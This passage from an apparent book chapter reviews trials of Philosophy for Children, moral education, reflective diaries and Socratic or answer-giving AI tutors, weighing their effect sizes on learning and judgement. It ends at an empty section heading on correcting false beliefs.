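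Positive Action had improved both behaviour and schoolwork in an earlier study in Hawaii, so a good result in one place may not hold in another. Results also changed over time, so a short trial can mislead. The programme Love in a Big World gave children 30 weeks of reading, writing and discussion about traits such as honesty and self-control. After the first year, its pupils were more altruistic than the comparison group. By the third year, this gain had disappeared, and they felt less safe at school and were less engaged with learning.

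### The first Philosophy for Children trial

Philosophy for Children is closer to what a questioning tutor does. Matthew Lipman, a professor in New Jersey, began it in 1970, and schools in 60 countries have adopted some version of it. *Philosophy for Children* (Gorard, Siddiqui and See, 2015) describes sessions in England, where a charity called SAPERE trains the teachers. The children sit in a circle, and the teacher shows them a story, picture or film that raises an issue such as truth, fairness or bullying. After a minute of silent thought, they make up questions in small groups, and the class votes on which one to discuss. Everyone has to give reasons, whether they agree or disagree. The teacher tries to model intellectual humility by showing a willingness to drop an opinion when somebody gives a good argument against it.

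The children think of the questions themselves, which is exactly the skill that users of a questioning tutor may never get to practise.

The early studies were promising but small. Gorard and colleagues cite a review that found an average effect of 0.43, and a study in Dundee that found an effect of 0.7 on a reasoning test after 16 months. The Dundee researchers had complete results for only 115 of the 177 pupils. Some other studies used a reasoning test that Lipman's institute commissioned to fit its own curriculum, which gave the philosophy pupils an advantage.

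Gorard and colleagues ran the first large trial in 2013 for the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in English schools. They randomly assigned 22 schools to start philosophy lessons, usually once a week, and 26 to wait. At the start, 3,159 pupils aged about eight to ten took the Cognitive Abilities Test, which measures reasoning with words, numbers and shapes. For the older year group, 1,529 pupils, the researchers also obtained national test results from the end of primary school. These were the effect sizes after about a year:

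| Test | All pupils | Pupils eligible for free school meals |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Maths | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Writing | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Cognitive Abilities Test | 0.07 | −0.02 |

The foundation translated the overall reading and maths results into about two months of extra progress. The Tes article *Why it stands to reason that philosophy benefits learning* told teachers that discussing such questions "will ensure that they perform better in reading and maths".

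That was far too confident. Camden's *EEF defends philosophy report* describes critics' complaints that the researchers hadn't tested for statistical significance. Andrew Old, a maths teacher, thought it entirely possible that the results were due to chance. The foundation replied that it had rated the findings only moderately secure, with three "padlocks" out of five.

A rough calculation supports the critics. The trial assigned whole schools, with an average of about 32 pupils each in the national test results. When planning it, Gorard and colleagues assumed that 20% of the variation in scores would lie between schools. By the formula for whole classes given earlier, the number of pupils needed then grows by this factor:

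1 + (32 − 1) × 0.2 = 7.2

The 1,529 pupils therefore provided about as much information as 212 unrelated children, or 106 in each arm. A trial of that size can reliably detect an effect of about 0.38, roughly three times what the researchers found. Adjusting for the pupils' earlier test scores would have made the estimate more precise, but an effect of 0.12 could still easily have been due to chance.

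The philosophy pupils also started 0.16 standard deviations behind the others in reading and finished 0.04 behind. They may have caught up partly without the lessons' help, because a group that scores low partly by chance tends to score closer to the average on a later test. The starting gap in reading was widest among children eligible for free school meals, where the philosophy pupils began 0.30 behind, and this group also had the largest gain. The same children made no gain on the Cognitive Abilities Test, which is closer to what the lessons taught.

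### The second trial

The foundation paid for a larger trial to find out. *Evaluation of philosophy for children* (Lord, Dirie and colleagues, 2021) compared 75 schools that received the programme with 123 that did not. The trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of the effectiveness of philosophy for children* (2017), lists the main outcome, chosen in advance, as the reading scores of pupils eligible for free school meals, the group that had seemed to benefit most.

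Lord and colleagues found no evidence of an effect on reading or maths for those pupils or for the whole year group. The foundation gave this result five padlocks out of five and has no plans for a third trial.

Supporters of the programme can point out that many schools didn't deliver it properly. After two years, 35 of the 75 were below the expected level, including six that had never started, according to the Education Endowment Foundation. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering philosophy lessons to ordinary schools, and regular lessons might achieve more. Chance seems at least as good an explanation for why the first trial's effect disappeared as a difference in conditions. The foundation's current page on that trial, *Philosophy for Children*, describes it as a test under the best possible conditions, which would help to explain the change, but the 2015 report classed it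 as a test of whether the programme could work at scale.

In the second trial, 96% of teachers in the programme schools felt that pupils had become more respectful of other people's opinions, and 93% felt that pupils expressed their own views more clearly. The pupils' answers showed no such improvement, though researchers asked them only two questions, about whether they explained their ideas well and whether they could work with people who disagreed with them.

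The teachers' reports and the survey answers are both weak evidence. Teachers who have spent two years on a programme want it to have worked, and they can't see how the same children would have turned out without it. Two survey questions are a crude measure of how a ten-year-old handles disagreement.

### Whether reading and maths were the right outcomes

When Daily Nous' *Philosophy for Kids Is not Math for Kids or Reading for Kids* (2021) reported the second trial to an audience of philosophers, one parent asked why anyone would expect philosophy to improve children's maths. The trial tested maths partly because the foundation exists to raise the attainment of disadvantaged children. National tests are also convenient, since pupils take them anyway and few results go missing. The choice also reflected a theory that children who learn to reason will do better in every subject. That requires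 children to transfer what they learn from discussing fairness to working with fractions, which Willingham's work gives good reason to doubt.

In *Can 'Philosophy for Children' improve primary school attainment?*, Gorard, Siddiqui and See make the more modest claim that schools which value reasoning for its own sake can spend time on philosophy without harming attainment. The second trial supports this, and a weekly lesson that doesn't harm reading or maths may well be worth having.

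The two trials, which involved 246 schools, still leave open whether the pupils reason better. Neither trial gave them an unfamiliar dilemma and had raters score their answers.

A small study by the Philosophy Foundation and King's College London came closer to this by counting how often children successfully used thinking skills in class discussions. Emma Worley of the foundation gave the figures in a comment on the Daily Nous article. Over a 12-week term of philosophy lessons, the count rose from 20.75 to 26.25. In classes where the teacher also taught the skills explicitly, it rose from 24 to 39.25. This fits the evidence that stating a principle helps people use it. But the foundation was evaluating its own teaching, and it counted skills during the lessons, when the teacher was there to prompt the children.

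A good test should also detect harm. Another commenter had seen students learn that appeals to authority are a fallacy and then conclude that expertise doesn't matter, which would make them more critical but less wise.

### Discussing moral dilemmas

Moral-dilemma discussion was one of the three programmes that Brown and colleagues singled out for above-average effects. It grew out of the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who believed that moral reasoning develops in stages, from avoiding punishment, through keeping the rules, to applying general principles. He thought people move to the next stage when they meet reasoning slightly more advanced than their own. In a typical session, the teacher presents a case such as Heinz and the drug, asks the pupils to take sides, and presses them for reasons without saying who is right.

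*Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma, 1985) pooled 55 studies that used the Defining Issues Test. Programmes built on dilemma discussion had an average effect size of about 0.4, while ordinary courses in the humanities and social studies had almost no effect. Programmes shorter than three weeks also had little effect, which is another reason to distrust the large effects of single sessions in the later meta-analysis. Extending programmes beyond 12 weeks brought no further benefit.

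These results are encouraging for a tutor that discusses moral problems, but students who hear arguments from principle for two months may only learn to recognise them on the test's printed list. A high score also does not guarantee good behaviour.

### An ethics class and what students ate

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has spent years checking whether studying ethics affects what people do. In his survey with Joshua Rust, 60% of ethics professors said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But the ethicists were not detectably less likely to have eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal.

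Students were easier to influence. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) randomly assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to read and discuss either an argument against eating factory-farmed meat, with an optional video, or an article about giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

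The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, 52% contained meat in both groups before the class. Afterwards, the share fell to 45% in the group that had discussed meat and stayed at 52% in the other. In a follow-up with new classes, students again bought less meat after studying the subject.

Few studies of moral education have evidence this direct. It came from students' lunch purchases rather than a questionnaire, and the comparison group had an equally serious discussion about something else. The receipts covered only a minority of the students and only campus purchases, so some students may have eaten burgers elsewhere. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also couldn't tell which part of the teaching made the difference.

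Even so, the class may have persuaded the students without improving their judgement. It gave them an argument for one conclusion, and some of them acted on it. Students with better judgement would see the weak points in an argument, even one they liked, and would apply the same care to questions the class never mentioned. To test for that, researchers would have to give students good and bad arguments on both sides of a new issue. Similarly, a chatbot that changes what its users do has not necessarily made them wiser.

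### Writing about oneself in the third person

Of these programmes, the diary exercise that Grossmann and colleagues tested is aimed most directly at wise reasoning. They ran two experiments, with 555 people in total, to test whether writing about daily events in the third person helps people think more wisely about their conflicts.

The first was the four-week study of 149 people, mostly students in Ontario. Each day participants reported the day's social events to the computer program, which chose an unpleasant one for them to write about if there were several. On days with no such event they had no exercise, so they practised only about nine times on average. One week before the diary began and one week after it ended, they came to a laboratory, recalled a recent conflict and wrote their thoughts about it. Two raters who didn't know which group anyone was in scored these thoughts from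 1 to 5 on themes such as intellectual humility and attention to other people's views.

Nobody in the laboratory asked participants to write in the third person, and none of them did. The final session therefore tested how well they performed without help on a new problem, though one of the same kind.

People who had written in the third person improved, and their change was statistically significantly different from that of people who had written in the first person, who did not improve. But the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly. The third-person group had apparently started slightly lower, like the pupils in the first philosophy trial, so part of its gain may have been catching up.

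The second experiment was larger and more convincing. It lasted a week, took place online with 406 Americans and Canadians, and added a third group that kept a diary with no instructions about pronouns. All three groups improved:

| Diary | Average gain in wise reasoning |
|---|---|
| Third person | 0.31 |
| First person | 0.16 |
| No instruction | 0.13 |

This time the third-person group also finished significantly ahead of both other groups. The lead was small, equivalent to an effect size of roughly 0.16. A trial that compared only final scores would need about 610 people per arm to detect such a difference reliably, and this one had about 127. The other groups gained about half as much as the third-person group, either because keeping any diary helps or because people do better the second time they take a test. Grossmann and colleagues can't tell which, because neither experiment included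 a group that kept no diary.

Average scores also stayed near the bottom of the scale. Typical participants went from rarely mentioning the other person's point of view, for example, to mentioning it briefly a little more often.

It is unclear how long this lasts. The final tests came a week after the diary in the first experiment and a day after it in the second. In a survey one month after the first experiment, people who had written in the third person reported feeling more warmly towards those they had since been in conflict with, but the survey relied on their own accounts. Grossmann and colleagues say the findings still need independent replication, and they don't know whether the benefit extends to politics or financial decisions. Nadia's problem is partly a family quarrel and partly a financial decision, so the diary might help her only with the quarrel.

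These gains came from a fixed script that told people to describe their day and which pronouns to use. An AI reflection coach can respond to what a person writes. That should be an advantage, but its makers would have to show that it helps more than the diary alone.

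## Trials of AI tutors that ask questions instead of answering

Everyone who kept the third-person diary got the same instructions, but a tutor can respond to each person's mistakes. Teachers have long thought this is why one-to-one teaching works. Researchers have tested the idea mostly in maths and science, where answers are easy to mark.

### Human tutors and AutoTutor

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with a personal tutor outscored pupils in ordinary classes by two standard deviations. That would put the average tutored pupil ahead of about 98% of pupils in an ordinary class. In 2011 the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn reviewed the evidence and found a much smaller average effect of 0.79 standard deviations. Software that gave feedback on each step of a problem had nearly the same effect, at 0.76, while software that only checked the final answer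 had an effect of 0.31.

VanLehn also looked at programs that discussed the reasoning within each step, much as a questioning tutor does, and found an average effect of only 0.40. These averages come from different experiments, so they don't prove that the extra discussion did harm, but they also don't support the idea that more questioning is always better.

Even human tutoring may have an effect below 0.79 in ordinary schools. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 36 studies that put the effect of human tutoring at 0.32.

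The best-known early program that taught through conversation was AutoTutor, which Arthur Graesser and his team at the University of Memphis began developing in the 1990s. It asked questions that took a few sentences to answer, such as where a pumpkin lands if a runner throws it straight up. The program compared the student's words with a stored list of points that a good answer should contain. If one was missing, it gave a hint, then a more specific prompt, and finally the point itself. Graesser's team reported average gains of about 0.8 standard deviations. But in experiments that VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues published in 2007, students who read a short text covering the same content at their level generally learned as much as those who had the conversation.

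AutoTutor could teach only scripted material. The AI tutors in *StudentBench* (2026) planned their own lessons and wrote their own practice problems for the GRE, an admissions test for US graduate schools. Students learned about as much from them as from human tutors, within a margin of a quarter of a standard deviation either way. That margin is nearly as large as the effect of a typical critical-thinking course.

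### A hint-giving tutor in a Turkish high school

The most influential trial of a questioning tutor took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students either one of two maths tutors built on OpenAI's GPT-4 or no AI. They reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025.

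One tutor, GPT Base, worked like ordinary ChatGPT and gave the answer to anyone who asked. The other, GPT Tutor, had instructions to offer hints but not answers. Its instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

The school had already put students into classes at random, and the researchers assigned about 50 whole classes to the three groups. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, students practised problems with or without AI, and then everyone sat an exam without books or laptops. Independent graders marked the work, so teachers' hopes for the technology couldn't influence the scores.

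| Group | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base (gives answers) | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor (gives hints) | 64.5% | 31.7% |

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than students who had textbooks but no AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, an effect size of about −0.19. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group.

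The questioning tutor avoided the harm, but it showed no clear benefit on the exam, even though it more than doubled practice scores. A rough calculation from the published figures puts its true effect on the exam between −0.11 and +0.08 standard deviations, so a benefit of 0.3 is very unlikely.

GPT Base might have done harm by misleading students with its errors, since it gave the correct answer only 51% of the time, or by letting them avoid the work. If errors were to blame, students should have done worst on the exam questions that matched the problems GPT Base most often got wrong, but Bastani and colleagues found little sign of this. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", which supports the second explanation. A current chatbot would rarely get such problems wrong, which would improve the practice scores, but students could copy from it just as easily.

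The students misjudged how much they had learned. Those who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought it had significantly improved their exam results. Even high achievers were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. If students can't tell they have learned nothing extra when an exam follows within the hour, people who use a chatbot to think through their lives are unlikely to judge their progress any better.

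The trial's exam came straight after practice and used very similar problems, so it didn't measure lasting learning or transfer. GPT Tutor withheld answers, but unlike GPT Base, it also had the solutions, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers.

A smaller trial had a similar result. Chen, Mackey and colleagues (2025) gave some of 148 students an AI system that reviewed their mathematical proofs and a chatbot that answered their questions. Students with access did better on homework, but not significantly better in exams.

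### Small studies of critical thinking

Four other studies tested Socratic chatbots on outcomes closer to judgement, but they were much smaller.

*Socratic AI in K–12 Science Classrooms* reports a randomised trial with 90 tenth-graders. One group had no special teaching. A second learned science through argument-driven inquiry, in which students make a claim and defend it with evidence. The third did the same with ChatGPT's study mode. Students who used study mode gained more than both other groups in scientific argument and critical thinking, and also became more confident in their abilities. This is the most favourable result for a questioning tutor, because one comparison group practised argument without AI.

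*AI-Supported Socratic Dialogue Agents vs. Generic AI Chatbots* (2026) compared a Socratic chatbot, an ordinary chatbot and no chatbot among 90 male learners of English in Iran. Those who used the Socratic chatbot improved most in critical thinking and argument. The paper describes the study as quasi-experimental, which normally means participants were not randomly assigned, but also describes the learners as "randomly assigned".

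The other two studies were less encouraging. Blasco and Charisi, in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Students*, compared Socratic and non-Socratic chatbots in a randomised study of 122 students aged 14 to 18. The Socratic chatbot got students to engage more, but they didn't learn significantly more, and a larger share found it less helpful. When the researchers took the AI away, students struggled to apply what they had learned to new situations.

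In *An innovative Socratic method-based artificial intelligence platform for healthcare education*, Li, Yorke and colleagues (2026) asked 31 students in six health professions to try a system called the Socratic Playground for Learning. The students' belief in their own abilities rose by 0.57 standard deviations, but their critical thinking did not change significantly. The study had no comparison group and the students were also attending their normal classes, so the rise in confidence may have had nothing to do with the AI.

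| Study | Assigned at random? | Who scored the outcome | Tested without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Socratic AI in K–12 Science Classrooms* | Yes | Abstract doesn't say | Abstract doesn't say |
| *AI-Supported Socratic Dialogue Agents vs. Generic AI Chatbots* | Unclear | Abstract doesn't say | Abstract doesn't say |
| Blasco and Charisi | Yes | Objective tests, scorer not named in abstract | Yes, at least partly |
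| Li and colleagues | No, one group only | Abstract doesn't say | Abstract doesn't say |

The gaps in this table matter most for the two positive studies, because generous marking or access to the chatbot during the test could explain their gains.

The trial was also small, with 90 people split into three groups of about 30, so it could reliably detect only effects of around 0.7 standard deviations or larger. When a trial this small finds a significant difference, the estimate is probably too high, because a smaller one wouldn't have reached significance.

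A pilot with only 14 students shows another way a Socratic design can fail. In *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026), students on a research methods course used AI meant to challenge their thinking. Their scores rose on eight of nine measures of AI literacy but not on a standardised test of critical thinking. They used the AI most often to confirm what they already thought. Nadia could do the same by asking a tutor to check her reasons for refusing the loan and never asking how her brother might answer them.

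Pooling such studies makes the evidence look stronger than it is. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students' Higher-Order Thinking?* combined 29 experiments and quasi-experiments and found an average effect of 0.609, twice what Abrami and colleagues found for critical-thinking courses on standardised tests. The average was 0.863 for students who were good at managing their own learning and 0.284 for those who weren't. This difference is plausible because students have to decide how to use a chatbot, but much of the overall effect probably comes from weak comparison groups and tests taken soon after the lessons.

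### Tutors that step in after a mistake

GPT Tutor left it to students to ask for help. Newer designs make students try the problem first and start a conversation only if their answer is wrong.

Asher and colleagues tested an AI tutor that withheld the answer and asked questions that led towards it. The participants were 400 American adults, recruited online, who had failed to write an equation for fencing three sides of a riverside field. They practised on three similar problems, such as one about a fence with a gate. After each attempt, some saw only the correct equation, some saw a standard explanation, and some saw an AI explanation of their particular mistake. The rest chatted with the tutor.

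Participants who were questioned fixed 64% of their mistakes during the conversations. On later questions like the ones they had practised, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had read explanations. They also found the session more interesting and less frustrating. The questioning took nearly twice as long as reading explanations. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that it would take longer and teach nothing extra. An explanation tailored to the person's own mistake was no better than the standard one, which suggests the benefit came from making people correct the mistake themselves.

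This trial is good evidence for tutors that ask questions. It was randomised and preregistered, and the researchers excluded ten people whose typing suggested that they had used AI to cheat. However, nobody spent the extra time on more practice problems, so it is unclear whether the tutor's questions were the best use of that time.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment in Tennessee classrooms. More than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 spent one maths lesson on practice software. When they made a mistake, half of them got an AI tutor that led them through it with small questions, and the others saw a worked solution. Independently, half the pupils were given a mastery rule, under which they had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. A week later, the pupils took a four-question test in class.

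The mastery rule alone raised the share of pupils who got three correct answers in a row by 28.7 percentage points, so the software would have looked successful judged by its own records. But the pupils did no better on the test a week later.

Among pupils under the mastery rule, the AI tutor added nearly three minutes to the time they took to get back to a correct answer after a mistake. But they needed about one attempt fewer, and their next answer was more likely to be right. On the later test, 40.2% of the pupils with the AI tutor and the mastery rule answered the main practised question correctly, compared with 37.0% of those with the mastery rule alone. The difference, about 0.06 standard deviations, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.065). The two groups did equally well on a question about a topic they hadn't practised.

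The advantage also didn't extend to harder problems, according to FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*. That may be partly because many pupils with the tutor ran out of time before reaching them. One 50-minute session was unlikely to do much, but this trial compared the tutor with a better alternative than most trials of AI tutors have used. Pupils without AI had the same software, with the same videos and full worked solutions.

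Without such a design, many pupils ignore the tutor. In a two-year trial in 18 middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) added Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy, to daily maths practice. According to a summary by Asher and colleagues, pupils used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what Khan Academy's exercises achieve without AI.

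*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of AI tutoring under human supervision in five British secondary schools. The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, received different kinds of help after a wrong answer in maths. Some saw a prewritten hint, some chatted with a human tutor, and some chatted with an AI model that drafted Socratic questions for a human tutor to approve or change.

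On the first question of the next topic, pupils answered correctly 66.2% of the time after AI-drafted help, 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. The 5.5-point lead over human tutors is uncertain, with a plausible range of −1.4 to +12.4 points. The lead over hints is clearer.

Human tutors let about three quarters of the AI's messages through unchanged. They most often stepped in because the AI was still asking questions after the pupil had run out of patience. One tutor described the AI asking a child to dig deeper into a correct answer when the child wanted to leave. An unsupervised AI tutor would have to detect this impatience from the chat alone, without seeing the pupil's face. Nadia, who is tired and worried, may have even less patience for a fourth question about her values.

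### When an answering assistant helped

The Turkish results suggest that a chatbot that simply answers questions harms learning, but a German trial found the opposite. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students study an economics text for 25 minutes and then take a multiple-choice test without the text or the AI. Some students could ask an AI tutor about the text the whole time, others could ask it only after reading alone for 10 minutes, and the rest had just the text.

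The researchers expected the forced reading to help, as advocates of desirable difficulties would. But students with unlimited access scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with no AI, while students who had to wait scored only 0.13 higher, which was not significant. The waiting group sent a burst of questions once the tutor became available, while the others used it gradually as they read. The difference between the two AI groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.066), so it isn't strong evidence against making people wait, though it does count against assuming that any delay is good for them.

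The most likely reason the results differ from those in Turkey is the task. Bastani's students could get GPT Base to solve their problems for them, while Fischer's students had to understand a text, with no exercise to hand over, and each answer explained something they still had to remember. Fischer's students also couldn't take notes or highlight the text, which may have made studying without AI unusually hard. Those who knew less at the start gained more, as did those who said they were less prone to procrastinate.

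A trial at a university in Chile supports the idea that what students ask for matters more than which chatbot they use. For *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) built an assistant on ChatGPT for a seven-section econometrics course. Before the midterm exam, randomly chosen students got emails encouraging them to use it. The emails increased use but didn't improve marks. Before the final exam, a new random group got emails explaining how to use it as a tutor by working step by step, asking for practice questions and checking its answers.

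Those students scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in the final exam than students who didn't get the emails, and were 12 percentage points more likely to pass. The gain came from questions that required written reasoning, with no detectable effect on multiple-choice questions. Three emails are a very small intervention for such a result. But the advice might have worked partly by telling students how to revise, since asking for practice questions and checking answers are good habits with or without AI.

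This suggests Nadia could get some of the benefit of a questioning tutor by asking an ordinary chatbot to question her. But she would have to think of doing that, and stick with it when the chatbot could simply tell her what to do.

### The university trial with lower grades

In the trial by Liu and colleagues, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Hardly anybody used a questioning tutor, so the trial provides very little evidence about that kind, though its result looks like the strongest evidence that AI tutors do harm.

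Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access in the study ever opened the tool, and about 40% of those had a single session. The tool also gave direct answers by default. Instructors could switch it to a mode that guided students towards the answer, but only two had that mode on at the end of the term. Liu and colleagues report that about 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

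So few users could hardly have caused such a large drop. If they accounted for all of it, their scores would have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations on average (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. If the effect is real, the tool must also have affected students who never opened it. An official AI tool might have made students feel freer to use other chatbots, though this is only a guess.

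Chance could also explain the drop. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned only 30 instructors, rather than individual students, so one group could easily have ended up with more of the strict markers or demanding courses. Across all courses, not just those with matching sections, the estimated drop was 0.29 and not significant at the 5% level.

Bartanen concludes that many of the paper's main claims are unsupported or wrong. This criticism seems fair for the claim about grades, at least if it is read as a finding about AI tutoring. But the trial convincingly shows that adding a tutor to a course website doesn't make students use it, a problem that Liu and colleagues discuss openly.

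Fischer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by De Simone and colleagues in which GPT-4 improved learning only when combined with teacher guidance, structured prompts and material that matched the curriculum.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also found a benefit when instructors shaped the AI to fit their courses. Some classes had Socratic coaches that withheld final answers, but others had tools that explained concepts or answered questions about deadlines, so the benefit can't be credited to questioning alone.

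Teachers also assigned the work in a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor that 6,000 pupils in Arizona used over a school year. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The study wasn't randomised, and keen pupils may have practised more. Still, half the pupils reached that modest level of use, far more than the roughly 5% who typically use educational software as its makers intend.

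### From school subjects to judgement

Trials as careful as these are rare. In a Stanford University review from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found 52 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect among 1,686 papers on AI in education. They concluded that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when it does the work for them, though neither use has a consistent effect.

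Some of the newer American studies found that gains lasted between three days and a week. Whether they last longer is unknown. The review sorts results into literacy, numeracy, science and technology, other academic outcomes, and social and emotional outcomes. It has no separate category for critical thinking or judgement.

The warnings in this research probably apply to judgement. The students in Bastani's study let a chatbot do their work even though they had a graded exam coming. Someone deciding whether to leave a job has no exam to prepare for, so they are, if anything, more tempted to take a chatbot's answer.

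The successes are harder to apply to personal decisions, because GPT Tutor and Asher's Socratic tutor both had the correct solution to the maths problem in their instructions. They could therefore identify a wrong step and stop when the student reached the right answer. There is no such solution to whether Nadia should lend her brother the money. If a tutor steered her towards its own preferred answer, it would be giving advice in the form of questions. Without a preferred answer, it would need another way to tell good reasons from bad ones and to judge when she had thought enough.

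Parts of her problem are more like maths. A tutor could use the methods from these trials to teach her to use past loans to estimate the chance of repayment, or to spot that two of her brother's dates conflict. Its questions would have right answers, so she could find out whether she had improved.

Students in the trials were also given the problem and told when to start. In ordinary life, people have to notice for themselves that a decision needs more thought. The trial of study mode with tenth-graders offers some evidence on this, because it also measured metacognitive self-regulation, which means planning and checking one's own thinking. The arguments of students who used study mode improved, but their self-regulation showed no significant gain.

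## Trials of AI conversations meant to improve judgement

Most trials of questioning tutors have dealt with school subjects. Only a few researchers have used AI conversations to try to improve judgement itself, by making people humbler, less biased or harder to fool. Several of them changed what people thought about the topic discussed, but researchers have found it much harder to show that people then judged something new any better.

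### A twelve-minute lesson in humility

Mahjabin and Baten tested something close to a wisdom tutor. They randomly assigned 400 American adults to talk to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 about either intellectual humility or an unrelated topic: the American health system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

The humility conversation had three stages of about four minutes each. Participants first explained intellectual humility in their own words. They then applied it to situations and examined their own answers. Finally, they invented situations in which humility would help or a lack of it would cause trouble, and defended their examples. This order follows a scheme by Benjamin Bloom, the psychologist who reported the huge effect of personal tutors. In his scheme, learners progress from remembering an idea to creating something with it. The chatbot had instructions to keep each reply to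 20 to 40 words, with exactly one open question.

Participants rated their agreement with six statements about themselves, from 1 to 7, before the conversation, straight after it and two weeks later.

| Conversation | Average before | Change straight after | Change two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| About humility | 5.88 | +0.26 | +0.14 |
| About something else | 5.90 | +0.07 | −0.05 |

The humility group gained 0.19 points more than the other group at both later tests. It lost nearly half of its own gain, however, and the gap between the groups held steady only because the other group's ratings fell too. When Mahjabin and Baten report an effect that lasted two weeks "without detectable decay", they are describing that gap.

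The reported effect size is 0.46 straight after the conversation and 0.41 two weeks later, which would be remarkable for a 12-minute conversation. The 0.46 seems to come from dividing the gap of 0.187 by the standard deviation of the changes in people's scores, which was 0.45 in one group and 0.34 in the other. The scores themselves varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.763. Dividing by that figure, as the usual formula does, gives an effect size of about 0.25, which is a fairer figure to compare with the 0.30 that Abrami and colleagues found for courses in critical thinking.

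Averages also don't show how many people changed by more than measurement error could explain. Mahjabin and Baten calculated this using the questionnaire's reliability of 0.864, which means that about 14% of the variation in scores is measurement error.

- Typical error in one score: 0.763 × √(1 − 0.864) = 0.281
- Typical error in the difference between two scores: 0.281 × √2 = 0.398
- Smallest change that counts as reliable: 1.96 × 0.398 = 0.78

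Since the score is an average of six ratings, a person has to go up by at least five points in total to pass 0.78, for example by moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" on five of the six statements. In the humility group, 14.5% of people (29) passed, compared with 4.5% (9) of the others. The rate was about three times as high, but the conversation produced a reliable improvement in only about one extra person in ten. Some people started above about 6.2, which was too close to the top of the scale to pass.

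This calculation shows that some people's answers really changed, but not why. The questionnaire closely matched the lesson, so the chatbot may simply have taught them the answers. One of the three things it had to teach was "willingness to revise beliefs based on strong evidence", and the questionnaire's six statements included "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence." People can easily remember a lesson that simple for two weeks.

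Mahjabin and Baten reply that humble behaviour is hard to measure. Someone who stays polite in an argument may be humble or may just dislike conflict. They also cite research in which people who score higher on such questionnaires behave more humbly in some ways, such as looking for more information. This is a reasonable defence of using the questionnaire to compare untrained people, but a weaker defence of using it after a lesson on the same points.

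The paper also mentions that an earlier five-week philosophy course introducing students to intellectual humility didn't reliably raise it, and neither did a week-long philosophy camp for teenagers. It is easier to believe that the chatbot's lesson was closer to the test than that 12 minutes with a chatbot can do what five weeks of philosophy couldn't. A difference in how participants treated somebody who disagreed with them would be a much more convincing result.

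### Arguing with a chatbot that listens

Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to testing that. They ran two preregistered experiments in early 2025, in which 1,035 Americans rated their views on four divisive subjects, including gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. Participants wrote a few sentences about the subject on which their view was most extreme. Most then discussed it with a chatbot that argued the other side. One version was blunt, while another acknowledged the participant's points, hedged its own and ended its messages with questions. A comparison group chatted about firefighters instead.

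People who argued with either version ended up with less extreme views than the comparison group, by 0.28 standard deviations for the blunt chatbot and 0.27 for the one that listened. The chatbot's manner did affect humility. Talking to the listening version raised people's humility about the subject by 0.26 standard deviations. This was another self-rating, but the chatbot hadn't given a lesson on humility beforehand. People who had talked to the listening version were also more willing than those who got the blunt one to talk to a person who disagreed with them.

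Participants copied the listening chatbot's style while talking to it, acknowledging its points and softening their own. In the second experiment, Hruschka and Appel asked everyone to reply, later in the same session, to another participant's opinion on a different subject. The groups' replies were equally receptive, so the habit didn't carry over. This is one of the few tests of behaviour in this research.

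A less extreme opinion isn't necessarily a better one. The chatbot argued against whatever the participant believed, so it would have nudged people away from a sound view as well as a foolish one. Hruschka and Appel chose subjects where they thought some movement towards the middle would be healthy. They warn against using such a chatbot where, for example, one side's position is racist.

### Correcting a false belief

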